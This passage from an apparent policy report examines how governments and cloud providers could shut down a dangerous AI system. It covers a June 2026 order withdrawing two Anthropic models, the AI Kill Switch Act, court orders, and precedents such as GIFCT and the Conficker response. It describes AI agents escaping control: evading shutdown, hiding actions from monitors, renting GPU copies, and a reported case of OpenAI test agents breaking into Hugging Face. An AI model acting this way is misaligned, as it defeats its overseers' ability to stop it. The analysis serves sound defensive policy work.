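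Providers could also describe a specific plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would challenge them. In 2020 the department and the Federal Trade Commission promised to answer pandemic-related requests within seven days of receiving all the necessary information. That would be fast enough to approve a standing plan in advance, but far too slow to approve a shutdown when one is needed. Even if the department said it would not challenge the plan, the customer could still sue for triple damages.

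### How the June 2026 order reached the clouds

A government order avoids most of these problems, because a company that obeys an order has not agreed to anything with its rivals. The closest example is the order that made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to everyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted users.

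In a statement on June 12, Anthropic said it had received the directive at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time that day. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) still had access to Fable 5 at 9:01 p.m. and wrote a script that sent it a short message about once a minute. The last message to get an answer was sent just before 9:58 p.m., and the next failed at 9:59 p.m. The table shows how access ended elsewhere.

| Where customers used Fable 5 | Evidence that access ended | Who had to act |
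|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own service | One user's requests failed from 9:59 p.m. | Anthropic |
| Amazon Bedrock | AWS notice at 9:26 p.m., for all users in all regions | AWS, at Anthropic's request |
| GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant owned by Microsoft | Notice dated June 12, for all Copilot products | GitHub, after Anthropic's announcement |
| Google Cloud | No dated notice, but Anthropic later promised to restore access | Anthropic, Google or both |
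| Microsoft Foundry | No dated notice, but Anthropic later promised to restore access | Anthropic, Microsoft or both |

The AWS time comes from the notice that Pingoru copied, which records Anthropic's request but not when customers lost access. GitHub (2026) gave only the date of its suspension. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) list the launch of Fable 5 on June 9 but have no entry for its suspension that month. Nobody outside the companies can therefore calculate the shut-off gap.

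If AWS cut off its customers when it posted the notice, the cutoffs on Bedrock and Anthropic's own service were at least 33 minutes apart, about twice as long as a well-prepared system takes to restart. Willison kept his access for 4 hours and 38 minutes after the order, long enough for an agent to carry out about 740 actions at the pace of OpenAI's agents in July.

These figures probably understate how quickly the companies could act, because Anthropic was facing a legal order it disagreed with rather than an agent trying to escape, and had to work out how to comply and what to tell customers. But any order to a company that still controls its model would involve some of the same delay.

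Anthropic's other business on the same clouds continued. Virtualization Review's *As Mythos & Fable Flounder from Feds, Claude Flies on Foundry* (2026) reported that Microsoft announced the general availability of Claude in Foundry on June 29, even though the two newest models were still suspended.

One order was enough because, on every platform, Anthropic could either cut off access itself or ask the provider to do so. AWS (2026) had announced Fable 5 on both its own Bedrock service and Claude Platform on AWS, which Anthropic operates and AWS bills for. Anthropic could remove the model from Claude Platform itself but had to ask AWS to remove it from Bedrock. If an agent had locked Anthropic's staff out of their accounts, or if the managers had refused to comply, the government would have needed to order AWS, Google and Microsoft separately.

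### Could export controls stop a runaway system?

Export controls are badly suited to that second task. They govern who may receive a technology, and the June directive led to the models' removal for everyone only because Anthropic could not check users' nationality. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised developers and their customers to consider whether they needed controls that could check nationality. If developers build such controls, a similar order might leave the model running for every American user.

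An order about foreign users would also do little against an agent that an American firm runs on American machines. Openly released models are even harder to restrict, because US export rules generally do not apply to software that is already public.

According to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein concluded from the episode that the government has enormous power to treat advanced AI as a matter of national security, but that no coherent legal framework governs when it may use that power or what standard it must meet.

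The evidence behind the June order supports this criticism. *Redeploying Fable 5*, Anthropic's account of June 30, traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had used Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to produce a working demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic found that less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8 and the openly released Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. It still trained a new filter that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but the directive gave no details of the government's concern, so the company could not have contested the evidence before complying.

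Amazon also competes with Anthropic. Nothing suggests that its researchers acted in bad faith, and a large host is well placed to find such flaws. But even when a government order removes the need for an agreement, the provider that reported the flaw still has a conflict of interest. By acting on its report, the government may be taking a competitor's product off the market, the same danger that makes antitrust courts suspicious of agreements among rivals.

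Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that the public model returned 18 days after its withdrawal, so the error, if it was one, took time to correct. The government had let a select group of organizations back onto Mythos 5 a few days before the public model returned.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representative Ted Lieu's *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would create a power designed for shutdown. It would add a section to the Homeland Security Act giving that power to the secretary of homeland security, acting through the director of CISA. The bill's text is dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face announced the intrusion that brought the bill attention.

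The bill applies to "covered technology", meaning an AI system whose development used computing power that would cost more than $100 million at current US cloud prices. A model can therefore stop being covered as computing gets cheaper. If a model's training would cost $110 million today and prices fall by 10%, the figure becomes $99 million and the bill no longer covers the model, although it is as capable as before. The secretary would have to update the definition every year and could correct for this.

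A company is a "covered entity" if it operates such a system or a product that incorporates one, makes the system available to others (for example, through a hosted service), and, together with its affiliates, earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year. CISA would require these companies to keep the ability to stop the model from answering requests, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. CISA would also have to consider milder steps, such as slowing the system or moving essential services to a backup.

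The secretary could order a shutdown after finding, in consultation with the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, that a "covered incident" has occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
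- The system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario. Examples include changing its own safety restrictions and gaining access to its own weights without permission.

Only the second requires harm, so the secretary would not have to wait for casualties. But the incident must already have occurred, so strong evidence that a system was about to escape would not be enough unless its preparations, such as hiding its activity from monitors, counted as an incident.

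The definition also excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The bill might therefore not have covered the July incident that made it famous, because OpenAI's agents were taking an internal test when they broke into Hugging Face. The bill describes red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, so the government could argue that the exclusion ended when the agents got out. OpenAI could reply that the agents were still trying to pass the test.

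Once it received an order, the company would have to save the weights and activity records, notify users and operators where practicable, and confirm to the secretary that it had complied, all "as soon as practicable". The bill sets no deadline in hours or minutes for the shutdown itself. Notifying users could also warn an agent that used the model through an ordinary account, so the secretary would need to make clear that users should be told about the order only after the shutdown.

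A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. The secretary would then have five days to decide, and no response would count as a refusal. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., within 60 days. Enforcing the order before any review makes sense in an emergency, because a system that restarts in two hours would be running again long before a hearing.

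Disobeying an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day, ten times the maximum for other violations. That is a moderate sum for a large company, since Anthropic pays SpaceX alone about $41 million a day for computing. Before imposing the penalty, the secretary would have to give notice and an opportunity for a hearing, and consider good-faith efforts to comply. The attorney general could also ask a court to enforce the order, which might worry a company more than the penalty.

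### Would the bill reach cloud providers?

The bill lets the secretary order "the covered entity at issue" to act. The singular wording is not a serious legal obstacle to ordering several entities at once, since federal statutes normally treat the singular as including the plural, and nothing in the bill would stop the secretary from sending several orders together. The bill's limit is its definition of who can receive an order.

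| Company | Operates the system? | Offers it to others? | $500 million a year from it? | Likely to be covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading developer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hyperscaler that resells a developer's model | Probably, if it runs the service | Yes | Plausible for the largest | Probably |
| GPU cloud that rents bare chips | No, its customer does | No | No, it earns money from chips | No |
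| Mid-sized firm that has lost control of a licensed model | Yes | Only if it sells access | Unlikely | No |
| Invented company behind a hidden copy | In name only | No | No | No |

Amazon Bedrock is probably covered. More than 100,000 customers run Claude on it, and their spending on the model would reach $500 million a year if it averaged $5,000 each. Amazon's lawyers could still object that the bill refers to stopping a covered technology "of such covered entity", and that Claude belongs to Anthropic. Anthropic operates Claude Platform on AWS, so an order to stop Claude there would more naturally go to Anthropic.

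A GPU cloud that rents out machines fails all three conditions, even though it could stop the system by closing one account. Suppose a developer's model runs on Bedrock and on 32 chips that an agent has rented from a GPU cloud. The secretary could order the developer and Amazon to stop the model, and both might comply within minutes. The copy on the 32 chips would keep running, because the secretary could order only the developer to stop it, and the developer would not control it. Under the weakest-link rule, stopping the model on Bedrock would then achieve almost nothing.

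The secretary could try to use the annual update to extend the definition of a covered entity to companies that rent out chips. However, one of those companies could argue in court that the power to update a definition does not allow the secretary to add a different industry. Congress could avoid that argument by naming compute providers in the bill.

The bill also lacks several provisions that an order to many companies would need. It does not require providers to search their records for other copies or allow them to warn each other. It does not set a common time for several orders to take effect. It also does not explicitly protect companies that comply from lawsuits by their customers, although a government order would be a strong defense.

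The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), an opinion piece against the bill, opens with the kind of scenario it suggests inspired the idea. In it, a rogue AI attacking the power grid has changed the passwords on its own servers and locked out the people trying to stop it. An order to the developer would then go to people who were already trying to stop the AI. The owners of the servers could help, but the bill would cover them only if they also operated and sold the model.

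### Other proposals

In November, Feldgoise and colleagues listed Lieu's bill among several recent proposals to require kill switches. The others were a Senate bill (S. 5417), a House bill from Representative Tom Kean Jr., and an order by Governor Gavin Newsom of California. Feldgoise and colleagues noted that only some of the proposals would let officials order a shutdown. Requiring a developer to build a switch does little in the developer-run case if the developer refuses to use it.

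Newsom issued the California order on September 18, and its recommendations were due on November 16. A governor's order can direct state agencies, but imposing new duties on cloud companies would normally take legislation. Newsom's term ends in January 2027, so a successor would have to sign any resulting law. California could regulate many leading developers because they are based there, but a copy of a model might be running on machines in Texas or Finland.

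Britain considered and rejected an amendment that would have targeted data centers more directly. Such a power would suit the customer-run case much better than the AI Kill Switch Act does, because it would apply to whoever has the machines, regardless of who earns money from the model. It could also affect far more people, since shutting down a whole data center would cut off every other customer in the building.

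Anthropic's own draft bill would set a stricter standard. Politico published the confidential draft in October, after the company had been circulating it in Congress. The Next Web reported that the government could block a model only by proving to a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. This requirement would have made it harder to withdraw Fable 5 in June on the evidence the government had. The government would also have to wait for a court in every emergency. Anthropic said it would revise a part of the draft that overrode state laws.

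### How fast could a court act?

Without new legislation, a court might be the only authority that could compel an unwilling provider. Colgan and colleagues conclude that if private companies do not act voluntarily, the courts are the realistic route to a shutdown. They note that a court order could overcome a data center operator's refusal but would take time to get.

Federal judges can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side. The applicant must show in sworn statements that immediate and irreparable harm would otherwise occur. The order normally lasts up to 14 days. In an obvious emergency, the government might get one the same day.

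If lawyers needed three hours to prepare the papers and a judge needed one hour to read them, the order would arrive after four hours, twice the slower of the two restart times estimated earlier. The government would also need a legal basis. Fraud might provide one in the scenario of Colgan and colleagues, where the agent disguises its payments as consulting fees, but if a system had only copied itself, a judge might have no law to enforce against the provider.

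An order against the firm that runs the AI agent would not automatically bind every cloud provider the firm uses. Court orders bind the parties, their legal agents and others who knowingly act with them, so the government would be wise to name each provider. If it found another provider after the order was issued, it might have to go back to the judge.

Colgan and colleagues think that officials might quickly disregard legal obstacles in an emergency that threatened civilization. They worry more about a moderately dangerous system on identifiable machines, a case in which officials would still expect to follow the law. They also criticize current proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how anyone would carry out the decision. The AI Kill Switch Act partly addresses this criticism by requiring companies to maintain a working switch and CISA to verify afterward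 that they used it, but the criticism still applies in full to a copy on a GPU cloud.

### Who should be able to give the order?

In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier (2026) object that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who would trigger an AI kill switch, what it would shut off and when using it would be justified. They wrote at a time of strong public pressure. In a September poll they cite, six in ten US adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity.

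The AI Kill Switch Act is fairly clear that the secretary of homeland security decides, after consulting two other officials. A company would find it hard to get a mistaken decision reversed quickly, because the secretary also hears the first appeal. This concentration of power saves time in an emergency, but it would also let an administration pressure a developer it disliked.

The bill is much less clear about when an order is justified. Concealing an "action" from a monitoring mechanism counts as a covered incident, however minor the action. If a coding agent deleted an entry from its activity log to hide a mistake, the secretary could in theory shut down a model that millions of people use. The bill does require a proportionate response, so a court might overturn such an order, but only after the shutdown.

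Stopping one model everywhere would also affect every business that has built it into its own products, including hospitals and utilities. The bill directs CISA to consider the danger of disrupting critical infrastructure when it writes its rules, but it does not repeat that instruction for emergency orders. Only the covered entity can ask the secretary to reconsider an order, so a hospital that lost its software because of a mistaken order would have to rely on the developer to challenge it.

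## What have rival internet companies managed to do together before?

Rival internet companies have acted together against a common danger several times without waiting for a government order. They share digital fingerprints of terrorist videos and signals about people who abuse children. In 2009 they tried to keep the controllers of a computer worm from reaching millions of infected machines. In 2023 three competing cloud providers kept an attack method secret until they announced it on the same day. Competitors had to trust one another's warnings in each of these efforts, though none was a coordinated termination of compute.

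### A database of terrorist videos

On March 15, 2019, a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and streamed part of the attack live on Facebook. Facebook removed the 17-minute video after the police pointed it out, Fortune (2019) reported, but copies had already spread. YouTube and Twitter took hours to remove the copies on their sites. Facebook alone removed about 1.5 million copies in the first 24 hours.

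In 2017 Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), whose members share a database of hashes. A hash is a number that software calculates from a file and can use to recognize copies of it. When one member finds a terrorist video, it adds the video's hash to the database. If a user later uploads the same video to another member's site, that site's software finds the match and sends the video to a human reviewer, who decides what to do under the site's own rules. Adding a hash never removes anything from another company's site, and the companies exchange no user data.

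After the Christchurch attack, GIFCT's members added an emergency procedure, the Content Incident Protocol. They tested it at Europol's headquarters in September 2019, according to GIFCT's *Content Incident Protocol*, and activated it the next month after an attack on a synagogue in Halle, Germany. In September 2025, GIFCT replaced it with three kinds of activation. A Perpetrator Content Incident is for attacks that the attacker filmed, and it lets members add hashes of that material. A Digital Footprint Incident is for attackers who made no video but were very active online, and an Incident Advisory is for events that are still unclear.

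GIFCT's operating board decides whether to activate a Perpetrator Content Incident. GIFCT's *Governance* page lists Meta, Microsoft, YouTube, Discord and Twitch as the board's members for 2026. Google owns YouTube and Amazon owns Twitch, so the owners of the three best-known hyperscalers already sit together on a board that makes emergency decisions. But the board decides only whether members may start sharing hashes of content from an attack, and it cannot tell anyone to remove anything.

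GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026) counts 39 members at the end of 2025. Seven joined that year, including Anthropic, TikTok and GitHub, while X (formerly Twitter) left to focus on its internal safety work. The database held about 2.4 million hashes of roughly 408,000 distinct images, videos and texts. Each item had about six hashes on average, partly because people slightly alter videos to get them past the filters. More than 90,000 of the hashes carried the Christchurch label.

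GIFCT activated its incident framework 14 times in 2025, for a total of 35 since 2019. Its *Incident Response Activity* page lists another 21 activations between February and October 2, 2026, and its *News & Updates* page shows three more later in October, bringing the total to at least 59. Some of the increase may come from the broader categories that GIFCT introduced in 2025. But ten of the 2026 activations involved material filmed or produced by attackers, compared with two in 2025, so members have also had more practice with the most serious kind of incident. GIFCT's counts for 2024 differ, with seven activations reported in GIFCT (2025) and five in the later list.

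### How quickly GIFCT reacts

The best-documented activation of GIFCT's protocol followed a shooting in Buffalo, New York, on May 14, 2022, in which a gunman killed ten people at a supermarket and streamed the attack on Twitch. GIFCT was well prepared, having rehearsed the protocol with its members four days earlier (GIFCT, 2022).

Twitch cut off the stream within two minutes of the start of the attack. According to ADL, a US group that campaigns against antisemitism and extremism, GIFCT activated the protocol at 4:52 p.m., 2 hours and 22 minutes after the shooting began. An AI system would plausibly need slightly less time than that to restart from nothing.

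GIFCT's *Debrief on Buffalo, New York CIP Activation* (2022) explains that members were already warning each other before the formal activation. Some could therefore have started looking for the video of the attack earlier. This order seems sensible for cloud providers too, because a provider that receives an informal warning can start searching its customer records while someone else decides whether the incident meets the formal criteria.

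The video still spread across several sites, where the Counter Extremism Project's *Tech Companies Fail To Stop Buffalo Attack Video From Proliferating Online* counted more than three million views. Some links stayed up on Facebook for up to nine hours, and Twitter still had clips more than 24 hours after the attack. Both companies were founding members of GIFCT, so membership did not guarantee a fast response.

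The Counter Extremism Project also found copies on Streamable and Vimeo, which did not join GIFCT until 2024. A member that removed every copy from its own site could still carry links to copies elsewhere. GIFCT had announced the year before that it would add hashes of such links to the database, but it had not finished. ADL called the protocol inadequate.

Later activations involved far fewer versions of the attacker's material. After a shooting at a bank in Louisville, Kentucky, members added three hashes of a single video, according to GIFCT (2023). GIFCT's *CIP Activated in Response to Violent Extremist Event in Pirkkala, Finland* (2025) reports 53 video hashes after a stabbing. After two gunmen attacked the Islamic Center of San Diego, GIFCT (2026) reported about 110 distinct items.

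| Attack | Activation (US Eastern time) | Length of activation | Added to the database meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffalo, May 14, 2022 | 4:52 p.m. | 25 h 39 min | About 870 distinct images and videos |
| Louisville, April 10, 2023 | 12:02 p.m. | 15 h 58 min | 3 hashes of one video |
| Pirkkala, May 20, 2025 | 10:13 a.m. | 26 h 26 min | 53 video hashes |
| San Diego, May 18, 2026 | 11:18 a.m. the next day | 45 h 39 min | About 110 distinct images and videos |

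These figures measure how much material members identified, not how many people they kept from seeing it. GIFCT acknowledged after Buffalo that the number of items does not show how often people viewed or uploaded the video. A low number could mean that members stopped the video early or that few people tried to spread it.

In the San Diego case, the attackers broadcast the attack to a viewer on a Signal video call, and another viewer recorded it, according to CBS News' *Several people watched San Diego attack live on video calls, recordings show*. The recording later circulated on "gore websites" that admirers of mass shooters had used before. A site that wants such videos has no reason to join GIFCT. Similarly, a GPU cloud that advertised its reluctance to answer abuse reports would have little reason to join a coordinated shutdown.

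GIFCT has also had trouble with the scope of its protocol. When a livestreamed shooting in Indiana spread on X and Facebook, the research group ISD could not tell whether GIFCT had activated the protocol, because the attacker had no clear ideological motive. A shutdown rule that depended on an AI system's intent would have the same weakness, because someone would have to establish that intent before applying the rule. Providers could, however, check fairly quickly whether the system had opened accounts without permission.

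### Signals about child abusers

The Tech Coalition, an industry group that works against online child abuse, runs a program called Lantern. An offender may contact a child on a gaming site, continue the conversation on a messaging app and demand money through a payment service, so each company sees only part of the abuse.

When a company in Lantern finds an offender, it acts on its own service and can then upload a signal, such as an account name, a web address or the hash of an image. Other participants check the signal for connections to their own users, investigate and decide for themselves whether to act. During the pilot, the file-hosting service MEGA shared web addresses that Meta used to find and remove more than 10,000 Facebook profiles, pages and Instagram accounts.

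The Tech Coalition launched Lantern in August 2023 after a two-year pilot, according to its *Lantern Transparency Report 2024*. The *Lantern 2025 transparency report* counts 31 participants, three of them financial institutions. The program's current page, *Advancing child safety through signal sharing*, gives the number as 35, including OpenAI. Financial institutions can receive signals but not upload them. A GPU cloud that was willing to act on warnings but did not want to disclose anything about its own customers could take part in a warning system on similar terms.

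The table compares the last two years. The number of signals for 2024 comes from the Tech Coalition's *2024 Annual Report*.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Signals shared | Almost 300,000 | Nearly 1 million |
| Actions against accounts | 102,082 | 31,504 |
| Web addresses blocked or removed | 135,077 | 27,646 |
| Pieces of content acted on | 7,048 | 17,778 |
| All actions | 244,207 | 76,928 |

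Participants shared more than three times as many signals in 2025 as in 2024 but took 68% fewer actions. Many of the new signals may have concerned accounts that other companies did not host or had already closed. Alternatively, a few unusually productive signals may have raised the 2024 action count, since a single web address can lead to thousands of accounts. These totals are not enough to determine which explanation is right, but they show that sharing more signals does not necessarily lead to more action. They also don't measure how quickly companies acted on a signal.

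Eight of Lantern's 31 participants in 2025 did not meet its criteria for engagement. This matters less for Lantern than it would for a shutdown, because each account that an active participant closes is useful even if others do nothing. A shutdown follows the weakest-link rule, so eight inactive members could defeat the whole attempt.

Members of GIFCT and Lantern share signals, and each company handles its own enforcement. This arrangement has the lowest antitrust risk, and the Frontier Model Forum's exchange works the same way. But neither GIFCT nor Lantern sets a deadline for members to act or can overrule a member that decides to leave an account open.

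### Objections to shared blocklists

Civil-liberties groups have objected to GIFCT's database for years. In July 2020, Human Rights Watch, the Center for Democracy & Technology and other groups wrote to GIFCT's new director about secrecy, government influence and the loss of evidence of war crimes. An execution video made as propaganda may also be evidence for a prosecutor. If several companies delete it because it matches the same hash, it may disappear from most of the places where an investigator would look.

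That year the legal scholar Evelyn Douek called such arrangements "content cartels". Douek accepted that cooperation could sometimes be useful, but argued that it let a few large companies set the limits of speech across many sites without being accountable. A user whom one site bans unfairly can normally go to a competitor. If the competitors use the same list, that option may be gone, and the user may never learn that the list exists.

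GIFCT's main reply is that members make their own decisions and that hashes contain no information about users. It has also published and broadened the criteria for adding material to the database. The database was originally limited to material from groups on a United Nations list of al-Qaeda and ISIS entities, but now covers violent extremist material more generally. Companies that want to join must let users appeal moderation decisions, publish regular transparency reports and commit publicly to human rights.

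GIFCT also asked outside researchers to assess its hash-sharing database. A working group led by START, a US research consortium on terrorism, produced GIFCT's *Hash-Sharing Database Review*, which recommended ways to make the database more transparent and accurate. GIFCT said it would carry out the recommendations during 2025.

The assurance that each member decides for itself is only as good as the members' reviews. Members can record whether they agree with a hash, but at the end of 2025 only about 2% of hashes had such feedback. The vast majority of it was favorable, but members chose which hashes to comment on, so the feedback was not a random sample and is weak evidence about the other 98%. An old hash can also be impossible to check, because the company that submitted it may no longer have the original video.

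Lantern's signals can be more intrusive than hashes because they may identify a person. Before the public launch, the Tech Coalition commissioned a study from the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility. The *Tech Coalition Human Rights Impact Assessment of the Lantern Program* identified possible harm to privacy, non-discrimination and freedom of expression. It also warned that smaller companies might rely on Lantern instead of looking for abuse themselves, and that signals might lack the context needed to judge them.

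BSR recommended an advisory board, checks on signal quality and a process for reporting problems with signals to the Tech Coalition. It also suggested looking into outside audits and access for trusted researchers once the program was more established.

The Tech Coalition published a response to the study. Its current rules require companies to pass a vetting process and show that they can investigate signals properly, and Lantern does not automate enforcement. BSR noted in 2023 that participants were expected to review signals manually and find a violation of their own rules before acting. These safeguards help prevent mistakes, but manual review takes time, so a provider with 15 minutes to terminate an account would probably have to do most of its review afterward.

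### The race to block Conficker

Conficker was a worm, a program that spreads between computers by itself. It appeared in November 2008, used a flaw in Microsoft Windows and infected millions of computers. Each day, every infected machine used the date to generate a list of domain names and tried to contact them for instructions. The worm's controllers could calculate the same list in advance and register one of the names. Once security researchers worked out the formula, they could register or block the names first.

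At first, the researchers did this themselves. On February 12, 2009, about 12 weeks after the worm appeared, Microsoft announced a broader coalition, later known as the Conficker Working Group, and offered a $250,000 reward for information leading to the arrest of those responsible. The group brought together rival security companies, university researchers, several domain registries (the organizations that run endings such as .com) and ICANN, which coordinates the domain name system.

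Members shared samples of the worm, counts of infected machines and lists of domain names to block. Nobody was in overall command. ICANN had contracts with the registries that ran endings such as .com, but it had no similar authority over most national registries, which decided for themselves whether to help.

The first two versions of Conficker generated 250 domain names a day under no more than eight endings. After the group started blocking these names, the controllers changed the worm. Version C, which researchers found in early March, was programmed to generate 50,000 names a day from April 1, under about 110 endings, most of them national. The group had less than four weeks to find the people responsible for more than a hundred registries, explain the problem and persuade them to block a new list every day.

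The arithmetic shows how much one missing registry could matter. Each machine infected with version C tried only 500 of the day's 50,000 names, so it had a 1% chance of trying any particular one. If the controllers had registered k unblocked names, the share of machines they could reach that day was approximately

1 − 0.99ᵏ

If the registries overlooked one name, the controllers could use it to reach about 1% of the machines. But if a single registry did nothing, and the names were spread evenly over 110 endings, the controllers would have about 455 names to choose from. By registering 70 of them, they could reach half of the machines in a day. With all 455 they could reach 99%, even though the other registries had blocked more than 99% of the list.

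The earlier versions of the worm left even less room for error, since each infected machine tried all 250 names and a single unblocked name could reach nearly all of the machines. The list changed every day, so a registry that acted a day late blocked names the worm no longer used, which was as bad as not taking part.

The group could calculate the lists weeks ahead and send them out early, an advantage cloud providers would lack. But the registries could not block every name, because some already belonged to legitimate users. Southwest Airlines, for example, owned wnsux.com, which was due to come up on March 13, 2009.

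The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study funded by the US Department of Homeland Security, collected the lessons from the effort against the Conficker worm. According to iTnews' *Conficker Working Group identifies successes and failures*, the working group considered its biggest success to be preventing the worm's author from gaining control of the infected machines, and its biggest failure to be its inability to clean them. Dark Reading's *Combating Conficker* (2011) reported that millions of machines were still infected two years after the effort began. A comparable outcome for an AI system would be cutting off its instructions but leaving copies of it running.

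The controllers also got past the blocks more than once. Version C arrived only as an update to machines that already had an earlier version, so the controllers must have found some way to reach them. Version C could also receive updates directly from other infected machines, without using a domain name. According to ICANN's *Conficker Summary and Review*, another variant, E, was active on previously infected machines in April. It removed itself in May but left this machine-to-machine network in place, and the registries could not block that route even by working together.

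In its summary, ICANN called trust a critical element of the cooperation. People who already knew each other could pass on a list and expect others to act on it, but trust did not determine what registries' contracts allowed. ICANN (2010) described the containment effort, which lasted nearly a year, and the attempts to prepare better for the next one. One result was a fast procedure, introduced in October 2009, that lets a registry facing a security emergency ask ICANN to waive contract terms that would prevent it from responding. Cloud providers could write a similar emergency exception into their customer contracts in advance.

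### Three clouds keep a secret

In late August 2023, Amazon, Cloudflare and Google each noticed unusually large attacks on websites they protected. The attackers were trying to overwhelm the sites with requests. Cloudflare recorded a peak of 201 million requests a second, Amazon 155 million and Google 398 million. The largest attack Google saw the year before peaked at 46 million.

The attackers exploited a feature of HTTP/2, a standard that browsers and websites use to communicate. HTTP/2 lets a browser send many requests over one connection, but servers usually limit how many can be open at once, often to about 100. With that limit, if each request takes a tenth of a second, one connection can make about 1,000 requests a second. The attackers canceled each request immediately after sending it. Canceled requests no longer counted toward the limit, so the attackers could keep sending more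 as fast as their connection allowed, even though the server had already started working on each one. The method became known as "Rapid Reset".

The HTTP/2 Rapid Reset flaw let a fairly small number of machines mount a very large attack. The attack on Cloudflare came from about 20,000 computers, each sending roughly 10,000 requests a second on average. Cloudflare reported that the first wave affected about 1% of requests to the sites it served, before the company improved its defenses.

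Although the three companies compete to sell protection against this kind of attack, they exchanged details of the attacks and ways to stop them, and worked with the makers of web server software on fixes. Any of them could have announced the flaw alone, but they announced it together on October 10, 46 days after Cloudflare first noticed the attacks. Microsoft and other software makers published fixes the same day, and CISA issued an alert.

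The delay gave the largest clouds time to protect their customers before more attackers learned the method. But people who ran their own servers and had not been told in advance learned about the method when those attackers did, and had to rush to install the fixes. The fixes were also incomplete. In August 2025, researchers published a variation called "MadeYouReset", which makes the server cancel the requests itself and so avoids many of the defenses against the original method.

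Rapid Reset is an encouraging precedent for coordinated termination because direct competitors kept a plan secret for weeks and carried it out on an agreed date. However, keeping the secret was easier than it would be during a shutdown. The attackers already knew the method, so a leak would have helped other criminals but would not have let the original attackers escape. Each company could also protect its own customers without waiting for the others.

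### The four efforts compared

The table compares the four efforts. Their legal protection differs because the companies were doing different things. Only the Conficker group needed more than a hundred organizations to block something on the same day.

| Effort | Speed | Membership | Legal cover | Non-members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIFCT | 2 h 22 min to formal activation after Buffalo, with earlier informal warnings | 39 platforms at the end of 2025, admitted under six criteria | Information-sharing agreement, with each member enforcing its own rules | Have no access to the database and may keep hosting the material |
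| Lantern | Continuous sharing, with no deadline to act | 35 vetted companies | Separate decisions by each company; US law also requires online services to report child abuse material they find | Receive no signals |
| Conficker Working Group | 12 weeks to the public launch, then daily blocking | Security companies, researchers, ICANN and more than 100 cooperating registries | Registries' own rules and contracts, with ICANN's waiver procedure only afterward | The group had to recruit them, because one missing registry could undo the rest |
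| Rapid Reset | 46 days from the first attacks to the joint announcement | Three clouds, working with software makers | Cyberthreat sharing, which the 2015 act exempts from antitrust law | Learned of the method on the day of the announcement |

Even the fastest of these times is too slow for an AI system that can restart in 15 minutes. GIFCT might respond faster if a standing rule triggered activation when the criteria were met, without a board decision. In the Conficker case, the registries acted every day once they had the lists. Most of the delay came from recruiting people, agreeing on what had happened and deciding whether it qualified, and providers could do all of this in advance.

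### Why an AI system would be a harder target

The companies in these efforts acted against videos, abusive accounts, domain names and an attack method, and none had to cut off a large paying customer. Removing a terrorist video costs a platform almost nothing, and blocking an unregistered domain name costs a registry at most a small fee. SpaceX would lose about $41 million in revenue for each day it cut off Anthropic. A provider's willingness to share hashes is therefore weak evidence that it would give up a major contract on a competitor's warning.

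A large customer can also sue, and would have a strong reason to. People who lose an account because of Lantern's signals rarely have the money for an antitrust case, and few would want to explain in court why they lost it. When AWS suspended Parler, the company sued, but AWS had acted alone.

Most targets of these earlier efforts could not react. A deleted video does not copy itself to another site, although people may upload it again. Conficker comes closest to an exception. Its human controllers responded to the blocks by increasing its daily list of domain names 200-fold and adding a communication route that did not depend on domain names, but they had to write and distribute a new version, which took weeks. A capable AI agent might notice the first termination and start moving elsewhere within minutes.

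Hashes would also be much less useful against a model than against a video. Even if cloud providers could look at their customers' files, changing a few numbers in the weights would change the file's conventional hash without noticeably affecting the model's behavior. If the system ran an unaltered copy of an openly released model such as Kimi K3, that copy's hash would also match every legitimate customer's copy.

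A mistaken shutdown could do far more harm than a mistaken match in GIFCT's database. A platform can restore a video the next day, usually with little lasting damage, but a hospital that loses its computing for a day may have to send patients elsewhere. The civil-liberties objections are stronger for cloud providers because if several of them cut off a company at once, it may have nowhere to run its business while it appeals.

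The older case of McColo, a web host, is closer in this respect because the target was a business that depended on its suppliers. McColo went offline in November 2008 when the carriers that connected it to the internet dropped it.

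## Why might a provider hold out, and what could the others do about it?

McColo was itself a holdout. It rented servers to spammers and other criminals, and kept them as customers despite years of complaints. A cloud provider that hosts part of a dangerous AI system could be just as unwilling to shut it down. It might also not know it hosts the system, or be unreachable because the warning arrived at 3 a.m. on a Sunday.

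A provider that doesn't act may be unaware, unreachable or unwilling. The others can't tell which for the first few minutes, because in each case they get no answer. An unaware provider needs better information, such as a payment card to search for, while an unreachable one needs someone on duty. Pressure is useful only if the provider is unwilling, and would achieve nothing overnight if its staff are asleep.

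### What would a provider lose by acting?

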